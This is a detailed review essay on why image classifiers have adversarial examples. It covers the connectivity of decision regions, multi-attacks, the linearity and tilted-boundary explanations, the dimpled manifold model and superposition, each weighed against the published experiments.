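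A straight line connects some adversarial images to a real image of the class they are mistaken for, and the network's label stays the same along it. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of a goose and moved toward one of a Scottish terrier. Each step was perpendicular to the loss gradient, apart from a small correction to keep the network confident. The final image looked like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 labelled it a goose with high confidence, both there and along the whole straight line back to the original goose. The method worked for every pairing of five photographs from different classes.

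The goose region therefore has long arms that reach almost to photographs of other classes. Each arm ends just beyond the final image, where the network's confidence falls sharply. This is consistent with the barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured, because they altered the other photograph directly instead of moving toward it from inside the class. Both kinds of adversarial image can exist near the same photograph.

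*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, with CIFAR-10-style classes, 89% of the straight lines between correctly labelled test images of ships stayed in the ship class. Chains of these lines joined all the ships. The chains do not establish the paper's claim that the region is star-shaped, which would require one point with a straight connection to all the others.

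### Why connection may come easily

Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that in some networks every class has a single connected region. The proof assumes that no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, that the weight matrices have full rank, and that the units are of a type such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

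The proof works backwards through the network. In the last hidden layer, each class has the highest score in an intersection of half-spaces, which is connected. Undoing each layer in turn keeps the region connected, whether the weights are trained or random.

The 2013 digit network with two layers of 100 units has the shape the theorem requires. With leaky ReLU units, each of its ten regions would be connected, however close its adversarial examples were to the images. But the theorem doesn't cover most photograph classifiers, because they have layers wider than the input. The first layer of a ResNet-50, for example, has over 800,000 outputs but only 150,528 inputs. Nguyen and colleagues constructed a network with disconnected regions by making a layer just one unit wider than the input.

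Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that in high dimensions, inputs with similar predictions are almost always connected, even in untrained networks. Their argument uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed cells link up. Suppose we divide the CIFAR-10 input space into small cubes and give each cube one of ten labels at random. Each cube has two neighbours for every pixel value, or 6,144 in total, so about 614 neighbours share its label. Nearly all the cubes with the same label would then link up, although the labels would be mixed as finely as the cubes allow.

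This remains a conjecture for real networks, because nearby inputs do not receive labels independently. But the example shows that errors can form a connected region and still be finely interspersed with correct labels. The mixtures of photographs are better evidence against such scattering. If ImageNet's thousand labels were scattered at random, a mixture of two pumas would be labelled puma about 0.1% of the time, rather than the observed 80%.

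### From paths to surfaces

A connected region can still have holes, like a ring. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a loop, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues. They tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changed. To do this, they divided the surface into patches, moved misclassified corners back into the class and split any patch that failed their checks. They tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet networks, and the surfaces for all 6,000 passed the checks.

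The researchers also tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but missed holes half that size or smaller. The software's success flag was positive even for a large hole because the program had reached its maximum number of subdivisions, so the researchers counted such cases as unresolved. On the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, the method filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for adjusted networks with random weights. The remaining loops were unresolved and might still be fillable.

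This resolution is too coarse to detect every barrier on the scale of an adversarial perturbation. The method accepted patches up to half a grey level per pixel wide after checking only their corners. For an input with 150,528 values, that is an L2 length of about 194, nearly four times the estimated distance from a photograph to CaffeNet's boundary. A denser check of two surfaces found other labels at 6 of 8,450 points, all inside patches that the method had accepted because they were small enough. The loops also started from ordinary photographs, so they provide little evidence about holes around adversarial images.

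### One perturbation, many chosen labels

In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) argued that the misclassified space consists of an enormous number of separate regions. He optimised a single perturbation that, when added to many images, gave each one its own randomly chosen label. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 224 × 224 pixel inputs, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. The largest pixel changes were well above the usual limit of 8 grey levels, so not all of these perturbations were small by the standards of other attacks.

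To estimate the number of regions, Fort imagined that N cells surround each image, each with a high-confidence label. In this model, a perturbation that reaches a cell around every image gives each image one of C labels at random, independently of the others. The chance that all n images receive their chosen labels is then (1/C)ⁿ. For at least one of N perturbations to succeed, N(1/C)ⁿ must be at least 1. If n_max is the largest number of images that one perturbation can control, this gives

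N ≈ exp(n_max log C)

With 100 images and 1,000 labels, N is 10³⁰⁰. Fort summarises the estimate as 10^O(100), a power of ten whose exponent is on the order of 100.

The formula counts combinations of labels across many images, and these don't require many regions around any one image. Suppose that there are only two labels and that each image has one flat boundary at distance m. Each image then has just two regions around it, both half-spaces. If the directions u₁, …, uₙ from the images to their boundaries are perpendicular to one another, the perturbation

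P = m(u₁ + … + uₙ)

reaches all n boundaries at once, and a slightly longer one changes every label. Its length is only m√n, so changing 100 images requires a perturbation about ten times as long as changing one. Leaving some of the directions out of the sum leaves those images' labels unchanged, so all 2ⁿ combinations are possible. For 100 images, the formula would give about 10³⁰ regions around each image instead of two.

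The same construction works with more labels. If there are 1,000 labels and the scores are linear near an image, the image's label depends on at most 999 independent directions. An input space of 150,528 dimensions has room for 150 such sets, all perpendicular to one another. Universal perturbations showed that real networks' sensitive directions overlap, so the construction shows only that multi-attacks don't require small cells.

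The map can be nearly linear around each image, but it can't be linear across all of them. In a linear classifier with two labels, P changes every image's score by the same amount, so it can't move one image from A to B and another from B to A.

Fort's test with noisy copies of one image fits this explanation. He tried to use a single perturbation to get 64 copies classified as 64 randomly chosen labels. When the noise was weak, the attack failed, as expected if the copies respond to the perturbation in nearly the same way. The copies became as easy to attack as 64 different images only when the noise was strong enough to reduce the probability of the original label to nearly zero. If tiny cells with unrelated labels filled the space around the image, much weaker noise should have been enough.

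Other results in the paper do require strong bends. Fort found a plane through an image of a biplane on which the points the network labeled "laptop" spelled "AGI". If the scores were linear across the plane, each label would occupy one convex area, which could not form those letters. But the separate letters, like the hole in VGG-16's map, may connect outside the plane.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, also distinguish a slice from the full space, where they consider an exact count intractable, so they counted the regions along lines between pairs of CIFAR-10 training images. For each of three network designs, this count correlated at 0.98 with the gap between training and test error. It is therefore a useful measure of how complicated the boundary is, but it doesn't show how many regions the full space contains.

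### Do the paths and the count conflict?

If each of ImageNet's thousand classes had one connected region, there would be a thousand regions, not the 10³⁰⁰ that Fort estimated. But his estimate concerns high-confidence regions, and one connected class could contain many of these, separated by areas of lower confidence. Vrabel and colleagues found high-confidence paths, which are evidence against this explanation for the few pairs they joined. Fort did not test whether any two of his regions were connected, so his experiment doesn't contradict the path searches.

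Even 10³⁰⁰ regions would not have to be small. Cutting the input space in half along each of 1,000 of its 150,528 pixel axes would produce about 10³⁰¹ regions, each spanning half the pixel range on those axes and the full range on all the others. A single connected region can also be thin, so the number of regions does not determine how thick they are.

The path searches also don't show whether the errors close to one image are connected to each other, because their paths run from an adversarial image to a distant photograph, far beyond any usual limit on perturbation length. Within such a limit, two flat boundaries on opposite sides of an image would produce two separate areas of error. Each area could be as thick as a flat boundary allows, and each of the two wrong labels could still have a single connected region in the full space.

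## Do broad regions show that networks are too linear?

Many of the results so far fit a boundary that is nearly flat close to an image, with a large region of errors behind it. A linear classifier has this geometry, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 both that adversarial examples occupy broad regions and that they arise because neural networks are too linear. Although linearity implies broad regions, finding them doesn't show that a network is too linear.

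If a classifier gives label A when a linear score is positive and label B when it is negative, cubing the score keeps its sign, so every image keeps its label. The boundary stays flat, and noise probing gives the same results. Yet the new score is far from linear. For an image at distance d from the boundary, extrapolating linearly from the score's local slope would put the boundary only d/3 away.

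The boundary doesn't have to be flat either. Suppose it is a sphere with a radius of 1,000 that passes 1.6 from an MNIST digit. If weak noise moves the digit 2.8 sideways, the sphere curves away from a flat surface by only 0.004 over that distance. Any gently curved boundary produces broad regions of adversarial examples if it passes close to the images. An explanation has to account for why it passes so close.

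### The case for linearity

The linear explanation starts from a dot product. A linear classifier with weight vector w gives an altered image x + η the score w·x + w·η. For an FGSM step, the second term is εmn in size, where m is now the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values in a photograph, weights of size 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the score changes by about 10.5. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.03.

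In the 2014 paper, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the network's label for an image from panda to gibbon. This is about one grey level, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore such small changes, but a linear one adds up their effects across all the pixels.

They expected deep networks to behave similarly because designers choose units that respond almost linearly, which makes training easier. Rectified linear and maxout units consist of linear pieces, and researchers tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the nearly linear part of their range. The group also tried networks with quadratic units, but every model that was non-linear enough to resist attacks had a high error rate on its training data.

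The success of FGSM supports this account, but only weakly. The attack uses only the slope of the loss at the clean image, and one step fooled the ordinary maxout network on most MNIST digits. But that step was several times as long as the shortest perturbations that work on such networks, so it could succeed even where the loss rose much more slowly than the initial slope predicted.

An experiment with twelve maxout networks counts against one rival explanation, that adversarial examples exploit quirks of individual models. If they did, averaging the networks' predictions should remove most of the errors. The ensemble still mislabelled 91.1% of the examples made to fool it as a whole, and 87.9% of those made to fool only one of its members.

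### Do different models make the same mistake?

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They proposed that neural networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Linear classifiers learn similar weights from different samples of the data, so networks that resemble them should share many mistakes.

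To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network.

| Model | Gave the maxout network's wrong label | Gave that label when both models erred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because the RBF network made fewer errors. Dividing the two columns shows that the linear softmax classifier erred on about 65% of the digits that fooled the maxout network, and the RBF network on about 29%. When it erred, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label much more often than the RBF network did.

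Linearity can't account for all of this agreement, though. Guessing among nine wrong labels would match the maxout network only 11% of the time, but the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time and matched the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network also has a strong linear component. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so any model that misclassifies a 4 is likely to label it a 9. The 30-point gap between the two shallow models in agreement with the maxout network is therefore better evidence for linearity than the 84.6% alone, although the two percentages come from different sets of digits. The group claimed only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the common mistakes.

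### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

Tanay and Griffin objected to the dot-product argument in 2016. The change in the score, w·η, grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, w·x, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

They tested this by training two linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary, to distinguish 3s from 7s. One was trained on ordinary images of 28 × 28 pixels and the other on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which have 51 times as many dimensions. Both mislabelled 2.7% of the digits. Making them mislabel 99% took perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions made almost no difference to the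 perturbation needed per pixel.

However, enlarging a digit adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so the evidence for its label grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the score had grown only with the square root of that number, the change needed per pixel would have been about seven times smaller at the larger size. The experiment shows that high dimension alone doesn't make a linear model vulnerable, but it doesn't rule out an effect of dimension when extra pixels carry less consistent evidence.

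Tanay and Griffin then constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and changing it further produces a genuine image of the other class.

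Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which is compatible with the half-black images. They also wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause" adversarial examples. The SVM contradicts this, because it is linear and has 10,000 inputs but has no adversarial examples.

### Tilted boundaries

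Tanay and Griffin instead argue that adversarial examples exist because the classifier's boundary tilts toward the images. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If a classifier gives a large weight to a direction in which the images barely vary, few of their labels change, but the boundary tilts and moves closer to all of them.

Suppose two classes have averages one unit to either side of a vertical boundary, and the images hardly vary in the vertical direction. If the boundary tilts by an angle δ, its distance from each average falls from 1 to cos δ, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.05 at 87 degrees. An attacker can then cross the boundary with a short, mostly vertical step.

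For images that follow a normal distribution, Tanay and Griffin derived how many labels a tilt changes. If v is the variance across the upright boundary, v_z is the variance in the direction of the tilt, and the angle increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of images that change label is

(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁)]

In their example, v_z is a millionth of v and the angle increases from 9 to 81 degrees. This brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image but changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

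They produced such a tilt by replacing 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise. Half of the noise images necessarily have the wrong label, so no classifier can get below a 2.5% error rate on new data. They trained one SVM with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, and one without. The distances in the table follow from the angles if each boundary passes midway between the class averages.

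| SVM | Errors on training images | Tilt | Distance from class average to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With regularisation | 2.2% | 3° | 35 |
| Without regularisation | 0% | 87° | 1.7 |

The second SVM used a direction that separated even the noise images, but this put its boundary about twenty times closer to the data. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. Both SVMs are exactly linear, and their errors fill equally broad regions (half-spaces), but the second is far easier to fool.

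The same thing happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation on the 3s and 7s, the tilt increased from 4 to 83 degrees. Test errors were lowest at an intermediate setting, and the additional tilt beyond it only overfitted the training digits. They suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, through a non-linear equivalent of the tilt.

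Another of their results casts doubt on overfitting as an explanation. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the SVM mislabelled only 1.2% of test digits even though its tilt was 86 degrees. A classifier can therefore have a steeply tilted boundary and still be accurate on new images, so ordinary tests of overfitting would not reveal the tilt. Tanay and Griffin did not measure tilt in a deep network, so their account of those networks remained a hypothesis.

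### Are linear models easier to fool than deep ones?

In noise experiments on MNIST, Tabacof and Valle compared a logistic regression with a convolutional network and concluded that the logistic regression "seems no more susceptible". If linearity caused the problem, one might expect the linear classifier to be more vulnerable, so they took the result as a sign that linearity isn't the whole explanation.

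Their measurements of the perturbations suggest the opposite. Fooling the logistic regression took somewhat smaller pixel changes than fooling the convolutional network. In the 2014 experiments, one FGSM step also fooled the shallow softmax classifier more often than the maxout network. FGSM exaggerates this difference because it finds the best possible direction for a linear two-label model but only an approximate one for a deep network.

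Neither comparison isolates the effect of linearity, because the models also differ in accuracy and in how far their boundaries are from the digits. Tabacof and Valle's logistic regression mislabelled far more clean digits than the convolutional network did, and a less accurate model may have its boundary closer to many images.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to vary linearity by training MNIST networks of a single design, with two hidden layers of 200 units, using different amounts of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Under FGSM attacks of increasing strength, the networks' accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so no amount of weight decay was consistently safer, but their confidence curves were clearly separated. Li, Fan and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong labels, but could not tie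 it directly to the loss of accuracy.

Weight decay is a poor way to vary linearity, though. Halving all the weights and the bias of a linear classifier lowers its confidence but doesn't change its linearity or any of the labels it assigns. Smaller weights could therefore produce much of the pattern that Li and colleagues found even if linearity had no effect.

They then replaced the final layer with designs that have no linear weights and don't require the class probabilities to add up to one. These networks stayed significantly more accurate as the attacks became stronger. This fits the idea that a linear final layer adds to the problem, but the researchers changed two things at once. They also used only FGSM, which they described as a weak attack and which gradient masking can defeat.

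### Many bends, but how straight?

A more direct check is to follow the network's response along the line from a clean image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an exact method for networks made of linear pieces. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so the response can bend only where a unit's input passes through zero. If that input is q at the start of the line and r at the end, it reaches zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The algorithm finds these points for the first layer, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece, and so on through the network.

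They used the method to test whether an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear piece, as they said the linear explanation assumes. The lines between the two crossed many pieces. For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of pieces per unit of length along the FGSM direction to those along a random direction was 1.36. For half of the images, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.76.

A large number of bends doesn't by itself rule out a nearly straight response. For example, a score could rise along a line of length 1 in 1,000 equal pieces, with slopes that alternate between 0.9 and 1.1. It would bend 999 times but never depart from a straight line by more than 0.0001. The higher count in the FGSM direction may be a side effect of sensitivity, since a direction that changes the hidden units more will push more of them through zero.

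Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that a nearly constant gradient would be enough for the linear explanation. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each piece along the line, weighting each difference by the length of the piece. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that the slope at the clean image poorly approximates the network's behaviour nearby, and that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

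This is much stronger evidence than the number of pieces, but it doesn't establish how straight the score is along the attack. The gradient has hundreds or thousands of components, and only its component along the line affects how fast the score changes there. A gradient could gain a perpendicular part two and a half times its original length, an error of 250%, while the score kept rising at the same rate. The 2014 line scan showed class scores with long straight stretches, but for only one digit. A more direct test of the explanation would compare the actual rise in the score with the rise predicted from the initial slope, over many images.

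Networks trained to resist attacks pose a different problem for the claim that networks are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones over the same distance, so they seem to be more linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to require models that were less linear.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if steepness matters more than linearity. A model with a gentle slope and a large lead for the correct label is hard to fool however linear it is, as the SVM on the half-black images showed. The effects of many small changes add up in any model that responds smoothly to them, but they fool the model only when their sum exceeds the lead.

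### Boundaries that cling to the images

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a reason why training would put the boundary so close to the images. Natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A classifier is trained and tested only on that surface, so it can use all the other directions in whatever way makes training easiest.

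Their simplest picture is a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue points spread across it. In their simulations, the network separated the colours with a nearly horizontal boundary rather than the vertical walls one might expect. The boundary lay close to the points, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. They call its shallow bulges around the clusters dimples. A very short step down takes a red point across the boundary, even though reaching a blue cluster takes a long step sideways.

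In this model, training has two phases. The boundary first moves close to the image manifold ("clinging"), then forms dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep slopes perpendicular to the manifold allow the dimples to be shallow, but they also leave each image with an adversarial example nearby. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from all natural images.

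This model also predicts broad regions. Shamir and colleagues describe the space above and below the manifold as vast half-spaces of images that the network assigns to one class or the other, though the images look nothing like that class. Long line scans and adversarial images that withstand noise therefore fit the dimpled boundary as well as the linear explanation.

The group followed a ResNet-50 during training on CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, consistent with the two phases. It was already small before training, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input space. The distance might fall similarly in a network whose slopes become steeper as it learns, even if the boundary doesn't cling to a surface, so the curve is weak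 evidence for the specific shape they propose.

They also restricted PGD attacks to directions along the manifold or perpendicular to it. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, which typically compresses an image to between a tenth and a hundredth of its number of dimensions. Attacks along the manifold needed significantly longer perturbations and made visible changes, such as shortening a plane's wings to make it look like a bird. Perpendicular attacks needed perturbations only slightly longer than unrestricted attacks did.

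Any subspace of that size would give a similar contrast in distance. By the formula that Fawzi and colleagues tested on random subspaces, an attack restricted to so few dimensions needs a perturbation about 3 to 10 times as long as an unrestricted attack does, while an attack restricted to the remaining dimensions needs one only 0.5% to 5% longer. The distances support the dimpled manifold only if attacks along it need perturbations even longer than the formula predicts. The visible changes are more distinctive, because a perturbation in a random subspace would not make a plane look like a bird.

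The model also applies to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered cat images so that a network labelled them as another class, altered images of that class so that it labelled them as cats, and trained a new network only on the altered images with these wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class.

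Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, using cats and guacamole as the two classes. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack lowers each cat by 2ε and raises each guacamole by 2ε. The new network has to put the lowered cats on the guacamole side and the raised guacamoles on the cat side. It can do this with the same boundary as the first network, which now passes ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamoles. The original cats are therefore still on the cat side. Shamir and colleagues consider this account complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues. Their account doesn't explain transfer, which they list as the main open problem.

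The main objection to explanations of this kind is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) used a generative model, among other methods, to produce altered images that stay approximately on the manifold. These attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks. Salvatore and colleagues likewise argue that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it in 2019.

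*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had classed such examples as ordinary generalisation errors, the mistakes any imperfect classifier makes on new images. If so, the dimpled manifold model could still explain the closer, noise-like examples. The higher success rate doesn't refute it either, since a small change in a generative model's internal code can change the pixels a lot. But a complete explanation would have to cover both kinds of error.

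### Competing explanations in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that researchers still had no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the linear, tilted-boundary and manifold explanations before proposing that adversarial examples arise because each class fills too many dimensions of the input space.

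*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) used adversarial attacks to estimate the distance from various points to a network's boundary. FGSM was much less effective at points far from the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so this suggests that the linear picture doesn't extend that far. It isn't a clean test of linearity, because the gradient of a loss can vanish even for a linear score once the model is very confident. Still, the success of one-step attacks near images is weak evidence about the rest of the input space.

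Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker could add up many of these small overlaps. This resembles the dot-product argument, but in their account the weakness comes from the overlap between features, not from linear responses as such.

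Their evidence is more experimental than most in this debate. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed the models' robustness, and training on adversarial examples changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. That experiment can't show whether superposition causes adversarial examples in a full-sized image classifier, because the training might reduce each separately. Testing that would require changing the superposition in such a network directly and measuring how far its boundary moves from the images.
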